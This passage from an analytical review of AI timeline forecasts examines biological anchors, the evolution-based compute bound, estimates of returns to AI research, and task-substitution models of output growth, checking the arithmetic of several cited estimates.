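### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the approach entirely in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He wrote it as a dialogue in which characters representing Open Philanthropy and some earlier forecasters defend their methods against him.

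Yudkowsky's main example is energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. The mistake is obvious because people know how neurons and transistors use energy, and the two processes have little in common. Yudkowsky argues that brains and AI also use computation in very different ways, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because nobody understands either well enough to see the differences.

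If Yudkowsky is right, a better estimate of brain speed would not improve the forecast at all, because his objection is to using the brain's computation to estimate how much compute AI needs. He also thought that Cotra's dates were too late, but that judgement came from his own views about AI, and one could accept either criticism without the other.

The energy example is less damaging than it looks. Ten V100 chips, enough for 1e15 FLOP per second, use 3,000 watts, or 150 times the power of a brain. Someone who knew nothing about chips and guessed the brain's 20 watts would have been too low by 2.2 OOMs. The guess would have been useless for dating AI mainly because electricity was never the scarce resource. Cotra argued that compute is scarce, and a comparable error in brain speed would move the neural network anchors by about 3.9 OOMs, or seven years. That is a large error, but a forecast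 with that much uncertainty still contains information. However, nobody knows whether the error for computation is similar in size to the error for energy.

### Karnofsky's and Alexander's replies

Shortly before Yudkowsky's dialogue appeared, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered sceptics of the report in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful as a rough limit on how long AI might take. In a later reply to Yudkowsky, he argued that Yudkowsky had misread the report as assuming that transformative AI will come from the machine learning methods of the time. On Karnofsky's reading, training one huge model with 2020 methods would be sufficient but expensive, and developers may well find a cheaper way.

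Treating the estimate as an upper limit answers part of the objection, because it assumes only that AI should not need much more compute than the estimate, not that AI works like a brain. But it means giving up what forecasters most often do with the anchors, which is to take the median as a best guess. It also assumes that the 2020 methods could do the job with the stated amount of compute, which depends more on the scaling law and the horizon than on the brain.

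Scott Alexander took a position between the two in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). He gave the report some weight on two conditions: that the things people build usually come within a few orders of magnitude of the efficiency of their natural counterparts, and that progress in AI follows compute fairly reliably. The first condition is a direct reply to Yudkowsky, because if engineered and natural systems tend to have similar efficiencies in other fields, a forecaster can expect some similarity between AI and brains without knowing how either works. But this reply is itself an analogy from other technologies, and it leaves a wide range of arrival dates. Two orders of magnitude in brain speed shift the date by 6.4 years in either direction and three shift it by 9.6, so the full range spans a decade or more.

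Alexander's later review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits the report with getting the importance of scale right. It also finds that events mostly favoured the report's assumptions over its critics', although a forecast centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". The report's success supports his second condition much more than his first, because researchers could see the benefits of scale in AI systems themselves, without an estimate of the brain's computation.

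### Models that inherit the estimate

The Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* both use the brain-based estimate to set the effective compute required for full automation. Davidson changed Cotra's distribution but kept the part based on the brain.

In the Full Takeoff Model, the user sets the compute requirement as a single number, with no separate input for brain speed. A user who thinks 1e14 is a better estimate of brain speed than 1e15 therefore has to calculate the change by hand. With the weights above, the neural network anchors fall by 1.8 OOMs, the lifetime and genome anchors fall by 1 OOM, and the rest don't change. The weighted average falls by about 1.5 OOMs, which brings the arrival date forward by 2.6 years at 0.56 OOM a year.

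## Evolution as an upper limit on the compute AI needs

The computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution was enough to produce human intelligence at least once. Cotra's evolution anchor, the only one that doesn't use the speed of the human brain, puts this computation at about 1e41 FLOP. Epoch AI describes the idea as treating evolution as a very large search through possible brains and environments. Forecasters often use the result as an upper limit, reasoning that engineers should not need more computation than natural selection, which had no designer.

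### How Cotra gets 1e41

Cotra multiplies three numbers:

1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP per second = 1e41 FLOP

The time runs from the first animals with neurons, about 600 million years ago, which is 1.9e16 seconds. Cotra rounds this to 1e16. The population is the number of nematodes, mostly tiny worms, alive at any moment, which is 1e20 to 1e22. The speed is based on the nematode *C. elegans*, which has about 7,500 synapses. At roughly one FLOP per synapse per second, its nervous system performs about 1e4 FLOP per second.

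Nematodes account for most of the total because they have been so numerous for so long. Today's seven billion humans, at 1e15 FLOP per second each, perform 7e24 FLOP per second, nearly as much as all nematodes (1e25). But before farming there were fewer than ten million people, according to *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012), a paper on what evolution implies about AI. Ten million people would perform 1e22 FLOP per second, a thousandth of the nematodes' total, and for almost all of the 600 million years there were no people. Cotra therefore assumes that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode.

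Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls all animals other than nematodes a rounding error, which may not be true of insects. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of insects at 1e19. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 1e5, insects would have 1e24 neurons in total. Nematodes have roughly 300 neurons each, or about 3e23 in total. If neurons in both groups ran at the same speed, insects would perform about three times as much computation as nematodes. If the typical insect has only a few thousand neurons, insects would perform about a tenth as much as nematodes. In both cases, the total stays within a factor of five of 1e41.

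Cotra centred her distribution on 1e41, with a long tail towards lower values, rather than treating it as a strict maximum. She thought engineers could improve on evolution in fairly simple ways, which would justify a lower centre. She left it at 1e41 partly as an "easy fudge" to make up for compute she had not counted, such as that needed for the evolution of the precursors of neurons.

### Where the figure of 1e45 comes from

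Alexander's review gives the anchor as 1e45 FLOP, without a derivation. It describes the same count of nematodes, so the figure should be 1e41. Two other calculations give results near 1e45, and the number may have come from one of them.

One starts from sunlight instead of animals. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, describe this estimate by the forecaster Ege Erdil. Earth has an energy budget of about 4e24 joules a year. At a temperature of 3 kelvin, physics would allow that energy to erase about 1e47 bits. Erdil then reduces the figure:

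- by 2 to 3 OOMs, because one FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures
- by 4 to 5 OOMs, because real systems do not reach the physical limit
- by 2 to 3 OOMs, because most of the energy does nothing for evolution
- by 2 OOMs, because Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin

That leaves about 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years. Given the ranges for the reductions, the total could be anywhere from about 1e43 to 1e46 FLOP.

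The other calculation uses Shulman and Bostrom's inputs. They put the number of neurons in the world at 1e25, and the simplest neuron models they consider take about 1,000 FLOP per second for each neuron. Over a billion years, this comes to 3e44 FLOP. The total is about 3,000 times Cotra's figure because the calculation uses 30 times as many neurons, 30 times as much computation per neuron and three times as many seconds.

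The estimate depends far more on the choice of neuron model than on the number of animals. Shulman and Bostrom consider models that need up to ten million times as much compute as the simple one, and others that need as little as a thousandth as much. They express the result as the speed a computer would need to repeat evolution in one year, 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP per second. Recalculating from their inputs gives the same upper end but a lower end of 1e34. The corrected range is about 3e41 to 3e51 FLOP in total, so Cotra's figure lies just below it.

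Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten Erdil's estimate by assuming that energy from sunlight becomes computation as efficiently as energy used by a human body or brain. They report upper limits of 2e40 and 6e40 FLOP, both below Cotra's figure. Those numbers do not follow from the method they describe. A brain that performs 1e15 FLOP per second on 20 watts performs 5e13 FLOP per joule. Multiplying by 4e33 joules, Earth's solar energy budget for a billion years, gives 2e47 FLOP, about three million times their brain-based limit of 6e40. An auditor should not adopt these lower limits without explaining that gap.

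### Designed search and natural selection

For 1e41 to be an upper limit, a search that people design must be at least as efficient as natural selection. There are good reasons to expect this. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of the selection was for other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Intelligence also requires more energy and slows maturation, so smarter animals did not always leave more offspring. Cotra adds that the number of animals depended on how many an environment could feed, not on how many a search needed. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste could save 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and see no good way to narrow that range.

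AI systems provide more direct evidence. Training AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, took about 1e23 FLOP, which the world's nematodes perform in a hundredth of a second. Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4, about two seconds of nematode computation. If designed training were only as efficient as evolution, neither system should be able to do anything interesting. GPT-4 did learn from human writing, which is in a sense a product of evolution's computation, but developers can use that writing too, so this does not weaken the limit.

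Jennifer Lin, whose review of Cotra's report Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, raises the harder objection that evolution explored a much larger space of designs than the algorithms of 2020 can. Brains have more complicated wiring than artificial networks, and the wiring can change during an animal's life. If none of the designs open to those algorithms can do transformative work, no amount of compute will make the search succeed.

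### The cost of an environment

Evolution also took place in the physical world, so the environment that tested animals didn't have to be computed. An engineer who repeats the process on a computer has to simulate some kind of environment.

Ahuja and Schmidt estimate the compute needed to simulate the environment, using two examples suggested by the forecaster Nuño Sempere. Running the hardware recommended for the video game Minecraft for all of evolutionary time would add 5e27 FLOP, and running a detailed simulation of Earth's atmosphere would add 4e29. Both are negligible next to the 1e41 FLOP for the nervous systems. But in these calculations, all 1e21 worms share one machine. If each worm needed its own Minecraft machine, at 5e11 FLOP per second, the total would be 5e48 FLOP. Simulating the environment takes less compute than simulating the nervous systems only if it needs under 1e4 FLOP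 per second for each worm.

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a blog post, objects to counting only neurons. When a person learns, the brain changes, so it makes sense to count the brain's computation. Evolution changes DNA, and selection acts on whole animals in their surroundings. The post therefore counts every atom, at one calculation per second. It gives a total of 1e70, but its factors (1e28 atoms per person, 1e10 people, 1e6 for other life and the environment, and 1e16 seconds) multiply to 1e60.

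Few people would think that much detail necessary. Shulman and Bostrom expect a purpose-built environment to work better than a copy of nature, and note that AI programs often learn in simple games or in symbolic mathematics. Their expectation is plausible, but it concerns what engineers can do, and the history of life provides no evidence for it.

### Whether evolution was lucky

The limit also assumes that a second run of evolution would probably succeed. The first run's success is weaker evidence for this than it seems.

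Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life, or on only one in 10^1000. Everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence did evolve, so that observation is certain in both cases and isn't evidence for either, which is known as an observation selection effect. If intelligence is as rare as in the second case, 1e41 FLOP would be enough for only one repeat of Earth's history, which would almost certainly fail to produce it.

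This reasoning follows the self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers of some kind, such as evolved intelligent beings. Some philosophers add the self-indication assumption, under which people should favour hypotheses with more observers like themselves. This multiplies the odds of easy evolution over the alternative by 10^1000, which almost removes the problem. But the conclusion rests on hardly any evidence about evolution. The self-indication assumption also implies that anyone who initially gives any chance to there being infinitely many observers like us should become certain of it. Anyone who finds this unacceptable needs biological evidence about how easily intelligence evolves.

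Evidence is useful only if it comes from things that were not necessary for humans to exist. Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as an example. Suppose it is equally likely beforehand that 1% or 100% of planets with observers have echolocating animals. Finding such animals on Earth then favours the higher figure by 100 to 1, because people would exist whether or not echolocation had evolved.

Intelligent behaviour has also evolved independently in several lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools, and one captive crow bent a wire into a hook to reach food without having been taught. Elephants, whose line split from ours about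 100 million years ago, also use tools. So the evolution of complex learning from a simple nervous system was probably not a freak event.

This evidence leaves several gaps:

- All these animals share the same planet and the same early neurons. If neurons were extremely unlikely to evolve, octopuses and crows would not reveal it.
- The common ancestor may have had some inconspicuous feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes evolved in many lineages, for example, but all of them use proteins that an early ancestor already had.
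- No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, so the last part of the path has no second example. Humans may have prevented one by taking over the niche.
- An octopus brain may work in a way that could never scale up to human abilities, much as a chess program can't be extended to other kinds of thinking.

The dates of evolutionary events help estimate how hard the steps toward human intelligence were when those steps are known to have happened only once. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson model evolution as a series of "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of finishing n such steps by time t is proportional to t^n, so planets that finish them all tend to finish late. Earth took about 4.5 billion years and had perhaps 1.1 billion left. With seven hard steps, only (4.5/5.6)^7, or about 21%,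 of the successful planets would finish so early. Many more than seven steps are unlikely, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees separated.

But this limits only the number of hard steps and leaves open how hard each one was. Hanson compares the problem to picking several locks within an hour when only the successes are reported. A lock that takes ten hours on average and one that takes a million years look alike in those reports, because both must have opened quickly by luck. Carter even took the fact that intelligence evolved late on Earth as a sign that it is rare, since it would be a coincidence if evolution's typical timescale matched the lifetime of the Sun.

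The same formula shows how much luck might add to the anchor. Suppose that one planet in 1e20 produces a civilisation that expands through space, as in Hanson's median scenario. Simulating 1e20 planets would add 20 OOMs. A computer can instead simulate one planet for longer than a real star would allow, and with n hard steps, running the simulation N times as long raises the chance of success by a factor of N^n. Raising it by a factor of 1e20 takes 3.3 OOMs of extra time with six steps, or 6.7 with three, the fewest that Hanson finds plausible. This fits Erdil's conclusion that luck adds at most about six OOMs. Erdil also argues that no correction is needed if everything that matters for general intelligence evolved in the last ten million years, because that is too short a period to contain a hard step in his version of the model. The examples of octopuses and crows suggest that much of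 it is older.

### Does a limit need a weaker analogy than an estimate?

In the Cold Takes post on bounding, Karnofsky grants that compute is probably not the only obstacle to transformative AI. A climate model tries to include every major influence on temperature, he writes, whereas the biological anchors leave out factors that are almost certain to matter. He therefore uses them to judge which probabilities are reasonable:

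| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

The evolution anchor matters most for the 2100 forecast, since Cotra projects that by then it will be affordable to run as many computations as all animals in history performed. Karnofsky's percentages are judgements. He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI did not arrive by 2060, which he would normally express as a 60% to 65% probability that it does, but he lowered the figure to 50% because he thinks such a striking claim carries a burden of proof.

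In one way, an upper limit assumes less than an estimate, since it only requires that AI need no more compute than evolution used. If AI turns out to need 1e27 FLOP, the estimate was wrong by 14 OOMs, but the limit still holds. On the 0-to-4 scale, the source data rate about a 2, because the dates are good but the computation per worm is a guess. The similarity claim rates at most a 1 for an estimate and perhaps a 2 for a limit.

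However, a limit has to cover every cost that could raise the requirement. Written out, the argument is

compute needed = (evolution's neural computation + cost of environment) × cost of luck ÷ advantage of design

The figures above give a sense of the sizes:

| Change | Effect on 1e41 |
|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom's neuron count and simple neuron model | +3.5 OOMs |
| A Minecraft machine for every worm | +7.7 OOMs |
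| Luck, with six hard steps | +3.3 OOMs |
| Savings from avoiding evolution's waste | −5, −10 or −25 OOMs |

The first two increases do not compound, because the Minecraft machines require 5e48 FLOP whatever the neuron model, far more than even the larger neural figure of 3e44. Adding the increase for luck brings the total to about 11 OOMs. If better design reduces the requirement by 25 OOMs, 1e41 is a very safe limit, but if it reduces it by only 10, the limit is too low by a factor of about 10. The safety of the limit therefore depends on how much more efficient designed search is than evolution, and the best evidence for this comes from systems like AlphaStar and GPT-4. Cotra gave a 10% chance that the requirement exceeds the evolution anchor, and thought 25% defensible but not 50%. Her first reason for these figures was the performance of AI systems.

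Cotra's forecast also uses the anchor as an estimate, because 1e41 has a 10% weight in its average. Including it raises the average of the logarithms by about 0.8 OOM. Someone who accepts 1e41 only as an upper limit should instead cut the distribution off there.

Karnofsky's defence is weakest for early dates. The amount of computation evolution used may be enough for AI, but that doesn't show AI needs anything close to it. He has other reasons for putting the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at no higher than 50%, such as the possible need for long training tasks and the time needed to assemble data and environments. By 2026, Alexander described serious forecasts as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

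## Returns to research borrowed from other technologies

The anchors are estimates of how much effective compute AI needs. How soon developers reach that amount depends partly on research. Forecasters predict the results of that research with the equation that *GATE* uses for chips. Charles Jones devised the equation for whole economies. Its key parameter, the returns to research (r), is the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If AI takes over AI research, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

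### The research equation

Economists call the equation semi-endogenous. Growth comes from research within the model, but it continues at a steady rate only if research input keeps growing. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of the technology, such as the number of operations a dollar buys, and I is research input, in researchers or money. θ sets the overall pace, and β (φ in *GATE*) describes how quickly progress gets harder as A rises. λ describes how well research can be done in parallel. If λ is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the pace, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

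The returns to research are r = λ/β. When λ is 1, each unit of research adds a fixed amount to A^β, so in the long run A is proportional to cumulative research to the power 1/β, which equals r. Doubling cumulative research multiplies A by 2^r. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, which is 14% more if r is 5.2, 74% more if r is 1.25 and almost nine times as much if r is 0.32.

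Progress can still accelerate if the technology does its own research. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of 1,000 AI researchers that run on a fixed stock of chips and take a year to double the cumulative research on AI software. Software is then 2^r times as efficient, so the same chips can run 1,000 × 2^r researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work. If r is above 1, the workforce has more than doubled, so that doubling takes less than a year.

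Each doubling of cumulative research takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. With r at 1.25, each takes 84% as long, so if the first took a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into 6.3 years. Davidson assumes that returns would worsen well before progress became infinite. With r at 0.83, each doubling takes about an eighth longer than the last, and progress gradually slows.

This feedback needs no new chips, because better algorithms can run on existing ones immediately. Better chip designs help only after someone manufactures the chips, so a high r for hardware does not produce the same effect.

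### From whole economies to chips

In 1995, Jones used the equation to explain total factor productivity, the part of an economy's output that labour and capital do not account for. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared research effort with progress in fields including chips, crops and medicine, and found research productivity falling in every field they studied. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

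This is evidence that β is above zero, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. An 18-fold increase is 4.2 doublings of research effort. Chip density doubled about every two years, or about 22 times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, so r for chips is about 5.2 (22 divided by 4.2). For the productivity of the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate r at about 0.32. The same equation therefore gives values of r that differ by a factor of 16, depending on whether a modeller borrows from chips or from the whole economy.

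The economy-wide evidence is also weaker than 67 years of data would suggest. US research input and productivity both rose so steadily from 1948 to 2014 that the data provide only about as much information as three data points for estimating β and λ separately. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the equation, they could not rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that research input, as measured, has no effect on productivity. They conclude that anyone who believes research drove US productivity growth must have other reasons to think so.

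### Where the values for AI come from

Most estimates of the returns to AI software research divide the growth of efficiency by the growth of research input. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measure input by the number of published papers. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a range of 1 to 4 for these returns in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and a central value of 1.2 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

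The last column shows each source's similarity to its target on the 0-to-4 scale used earlier. The target is future AI chips for the first row and frontier AI research for the others.

| Source of the estimate | r (range) | How it was estimated | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics chips, *Takeoff speeds report* | 5.2 | FLOP per dollar grew 28% a year; cumulative research spending grew 5.4% | 3 |
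| Image classifiers, *Takeoff speeds report* | 2.5, halved to 1.25 (0.8–5) | Efficiency grew 52% a year; research input in computer vision grew 20% | 2 |
| Chess program, Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | Statistical fit to the program's efficiency and the number of tests run on it | 1 |
| Computer vision, Forethought | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | Adapted from estimates for computer vision | 2 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | Growth of efficiency against number of papers | 2 |
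| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | Growth of efficiency against number of papers | 3 |

The hardware value comes from the source closest to AI, since AI runs on graphics chips. Davidson's estimates for other periods range from 4.3 for 2008–2018 to 7.1 for 1970–2008. The Full Takeoff Model lowers r as chips approach physical limits. The rough calculation from chip density also gave 5.2, but Davidson took most of the spending data from Bloom and colleagues, so the match is not independent confirmation.

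Davidson's software value depends on which researchers count as input. The 20% annual growth in input is for computer vision, but input grew by 36% a year in language processing and by 42% in research on graphs. Dividing 52% by 42% gives 1.24 without any discount, although that calculation mixes two fields. Removing the discount from Davidson's own value, which raises it from 1.25 to 2.5, brings full automation forward by about three years.

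Chess has the best data but is the least similar to AI research. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, between 2013 and 2024. Chess programs can be judged by whether they win, whereas much of AI research has no such clear test of success. They measured research input by the number of automated tests, so their fitted value of 0.83 describes returns to experiments more than returns to researchers. Dividing the two growth rates, 55% by 23%, would have given 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value. Davidson's software estimate comes from the same kind of division and could be wrong by a similar factor.

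Computer vision is a branch of AI, but researchers have only an average rate of progress for it, not a detailed series over time. Erdil and colleagues estimate r at 1.44, with a 90% interval of 0.82 to 2.42, by updating a broad prior distribution on that average rate. The same method gives about 1.1 for linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, and 3.5 for programs that test whether a logical formula can be true, so r evidently varies a great deal between software fields.

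Language models are the closest source for frontier research, but counting papers misses much of the research input, including unpublished work inside companies and ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models took from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore also tried OpenAI's own inputs. From late 2022, its compute spending grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85, where 0.69 means doubling every year. Compute made up about two-thirds of research spending, so weighted input growth was about 1.15. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, which makes r about 0.96.

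Changing the measure of input halves the estimate of r for language models, to below 1. The new measure leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise r.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

The research equation treats all researchers as interchangeable. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of research a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

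The model asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, which Tadepalli calls a software intelligence explosion. It keeps the research equation but gives each part its own returns:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research input

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research input)

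Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which the model assumes is below 1. An explosion requires both returns to be above 1.

If only efficiency improves fast enough, AI needs less and less compute for the tasks it can do, but the human-only tasks still set a ceiling on research output, however much AI labour is available. With σ at 0.61, halving the share of those tasks raises the ceiling about sixfold. If only capability improves fast enough, the fixed supply of compute must be spread over more and more tasks, and the number of AI researchers it can support does not grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of research.

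Tadepalli uses six inputs. Growth rates are continuous. The last column shows how much of the variance in whether an explosion occurs would disappear if that input were known exactly.

| Input | Central value (range) | Where it comes from | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 (0.42–2.02) | Four measurements on AI | 45% |
| Growth of research input | 0.86 (0.64–1.15) | Staff numbers at AI companies | 11% |
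| Growth of AI's time horizon | 1.93 (1.57–2.36) | Tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI | Almost 0% |
| Share of that growth due to software | 0.46 (0.31–0.71) | Estimates of algorithmic progress | 1% |
| How quickly long tasks become rarer | 1.31 (0.52–1.87) | Human completion times on METR's tasks | 2% |
| σ | 0.61 (0–0.83) | *GATE*, from evidence on capital and labour | 2% |

The efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli calculates the capability returns by converting growth in the length of tasks AI can complete into a decline in the share of work that only humans can do. On METR's distribution of tasks, each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the remaining work. Counting only growth from software, the capability returns are 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

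Across 200,000 random draws of the inputs, both conditions hold in 49%, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of draws, so it is the more likely obstacle. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produce an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Learning the other five inputs together would remove 24% of the variance, and learning efficiency alone would remove 45%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency and the other inputs.

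The low figure for σ, 2%, is notable for an audit because σ is the only input that comes from outside AI. σ matters little here because it affects only the capability condition, which usually holds anyway. But the 2% applies only to values of σ between 0 and 0.83. If σ were 1 or higher, the capability condition would always hold. The figure also depends on the borrowed research equation being correct.

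### Why 49% is not the probability of an explosion

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. It is the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, which is noisy and describes past AI development. The data also cover different periods, with the staff figures mostly starting in late 2022 and the main efficiency measurement running from April 2024 to November 2025. The model also leaves out some routes to an explosion. For example, if AI became better than any human at choosing research directions, the model would count this only as a gain in efficiency.

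The way Tadepalli combines the four efficiency measurements shows how fragile the percentage is:

- 1.17 a year for the fall in the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on science questions, with half the weight
- 0.99 for the fall in the compute needed to train language models, with a sixth
- 0.92 for the same fall in image classification, with a sixth
- 0.09 for improvements in language models that help equally at any scale, with a sixth

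The weighted arithmetic average is 0.92. A geometric average with the same weights is 0.71, which lowers the efficiency returns to 0.83. The efficiency condition would then hold in about a third of draws instead of 56%, so at most about a third could produce an explosion. Keeping the arithmetic average but leaving out the 0.09 value raises the efficiency returns to 1.26, and the condition holds in about 70% of draws. Each choice is defensible, and all of them use the same assumptions about AI.

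AI prices fall when models become more efficient, but also when chips get cheaper, when companies cut their margins, and when developers spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that prices fall 13-fold a year, a continuous rate of about 2.6. Using that rate, which doesn't separate these causes, would raise the efficiency returns to about 3. Tadepalli's 1.17 also comes from prices, but it excludes the effect of better hardware.

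### Whether experiments limit research

Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute that their experiments use. If research needs both, a huge AI workforce with a fixed number of chips might not have enough compute to test its ideas.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how this changes the condition for an explosion. If labour can easily replace research compute (an elasticity above 1), r must still be above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, fixed research compute caps useful research effort. An explosion then requires something they consider implausible, that ideas get easier to find as AI advances, so that progress would accelerate even with a constant human staff.

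One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so the change in compute per employee indicates how easily companies substitute one for the other. The elasticity is 2.58 when all research compute is counted, which allows an intelligence explosion. It is −0.10, effectively zero, when compute is measured by how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could run, and this rules an explosion out.

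The data can't show which estimate is right, because there are only 27 observations and the staff counts include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

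One reply is that researchers can design better experiments or learn more from small ones. Better algorithms can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run both twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers, both inputs double, and the condition is again r above 1, whatever the elasticity. This works if researchers can learn enough by testing models of a fixed ability. If they must always test models close to the frontier, each experiment still uses the same share of the available chips, so the number of experiments stays fixed.

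A compute bottleneck might still allow a large speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calculates that with an elasticity of about 0.83, unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times faster. If labour and compute start with equal weight in the formula, an elasticity of 0.61 lowers the maximum speed-up to about threefold.

Ho and Whitfill also consider an elasticity of exactly 1. At that value, extra labour always helps, but only in proportion to its share of research spending, which is about a third. This divides all their estimates of r by three. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, which is enough by itself to reverse the forecast.

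They also doubt that the research equation applies to change this fast. Jones wrote it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, while an explosion would multiply research labour many times within a few years. The equation has no limit on how much work can happen in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts almost instant progress, even though some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that models need a separate parameter for how well millions of AI researchers could divide up their work and combine the results.

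Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing their software progress. This would measure the effect of compute on AI research directly, but testing whether the results hold for the largest models would require a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations can afford.

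## Task substitution and bottlenecks estimated from past automation

AI may learn some tasks long before others, both in research and in the wider economy. Forecasters therefore need to know how much total output rises when machines can do only part of the work. The answer depends heavily on σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Several of the best-known models take σ from studies of how machines replaced workers in the past.

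### The ceiling on output

Growth economists often compare tasks to the links of a chain. Their standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 because of one faulty seal. Computers are a more ordinary example. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's remark that a desk computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

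The usual equation for total output Y is

Y = [average of y^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks]^(σ/(σ−1))

where y is the output of a single task. When σ is 0.5, both exponents are −1. Suppose every task starts with an output of 1, so Y is also 1, and machines then raise the output of half the tasks to a million. The average of 1/y falls from 1 to just over 0.5, and Y rises to just under 2. If the workers who used to do those tasks move to the other half, output there doubles, and Y reaches almost 4.

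The same reasoning gives a ceiling for any σ below 1. Suppose machines do a share x of the tasks in unlimited quantity:

1. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task with infinite output adds zero to the average.
2. All the workers move to the remaining tasks, where output per task rises to 1/(1−x).
3. The average becomes (1−x) × (1/(1−x))^((σ−1)/σ), which simplifies to (1−x)^(1/σ).
4. Raising this to the power σ/(σ−1) gives

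maximum output = (1/(1−x))^(1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli proves the same result for AI research, where x is the share of research tasks that AI can do. With x at 50% and σ at 0.61, output can rise at most 5.9-fold. AI labour equal to ten times the human workforce already raises it 4.3-fold, and a hundred times the workforce raises it 5.5-fold.

At σ = 1 the ceiling disappears, because unlimited output of even one small group of tasks makes total output infinite. When σ is above 1, production could continue even if people stopped doing the remaining tasks.

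The ceiling also depends on displaced workers finding other work. If they don't, the exponent falls from 1/(1−σ) to σ/(1−σ), and the 5.9-fold gain shrinks to 3-fold. *GATE* lets users choose between these two extremes.

### The values that the models use

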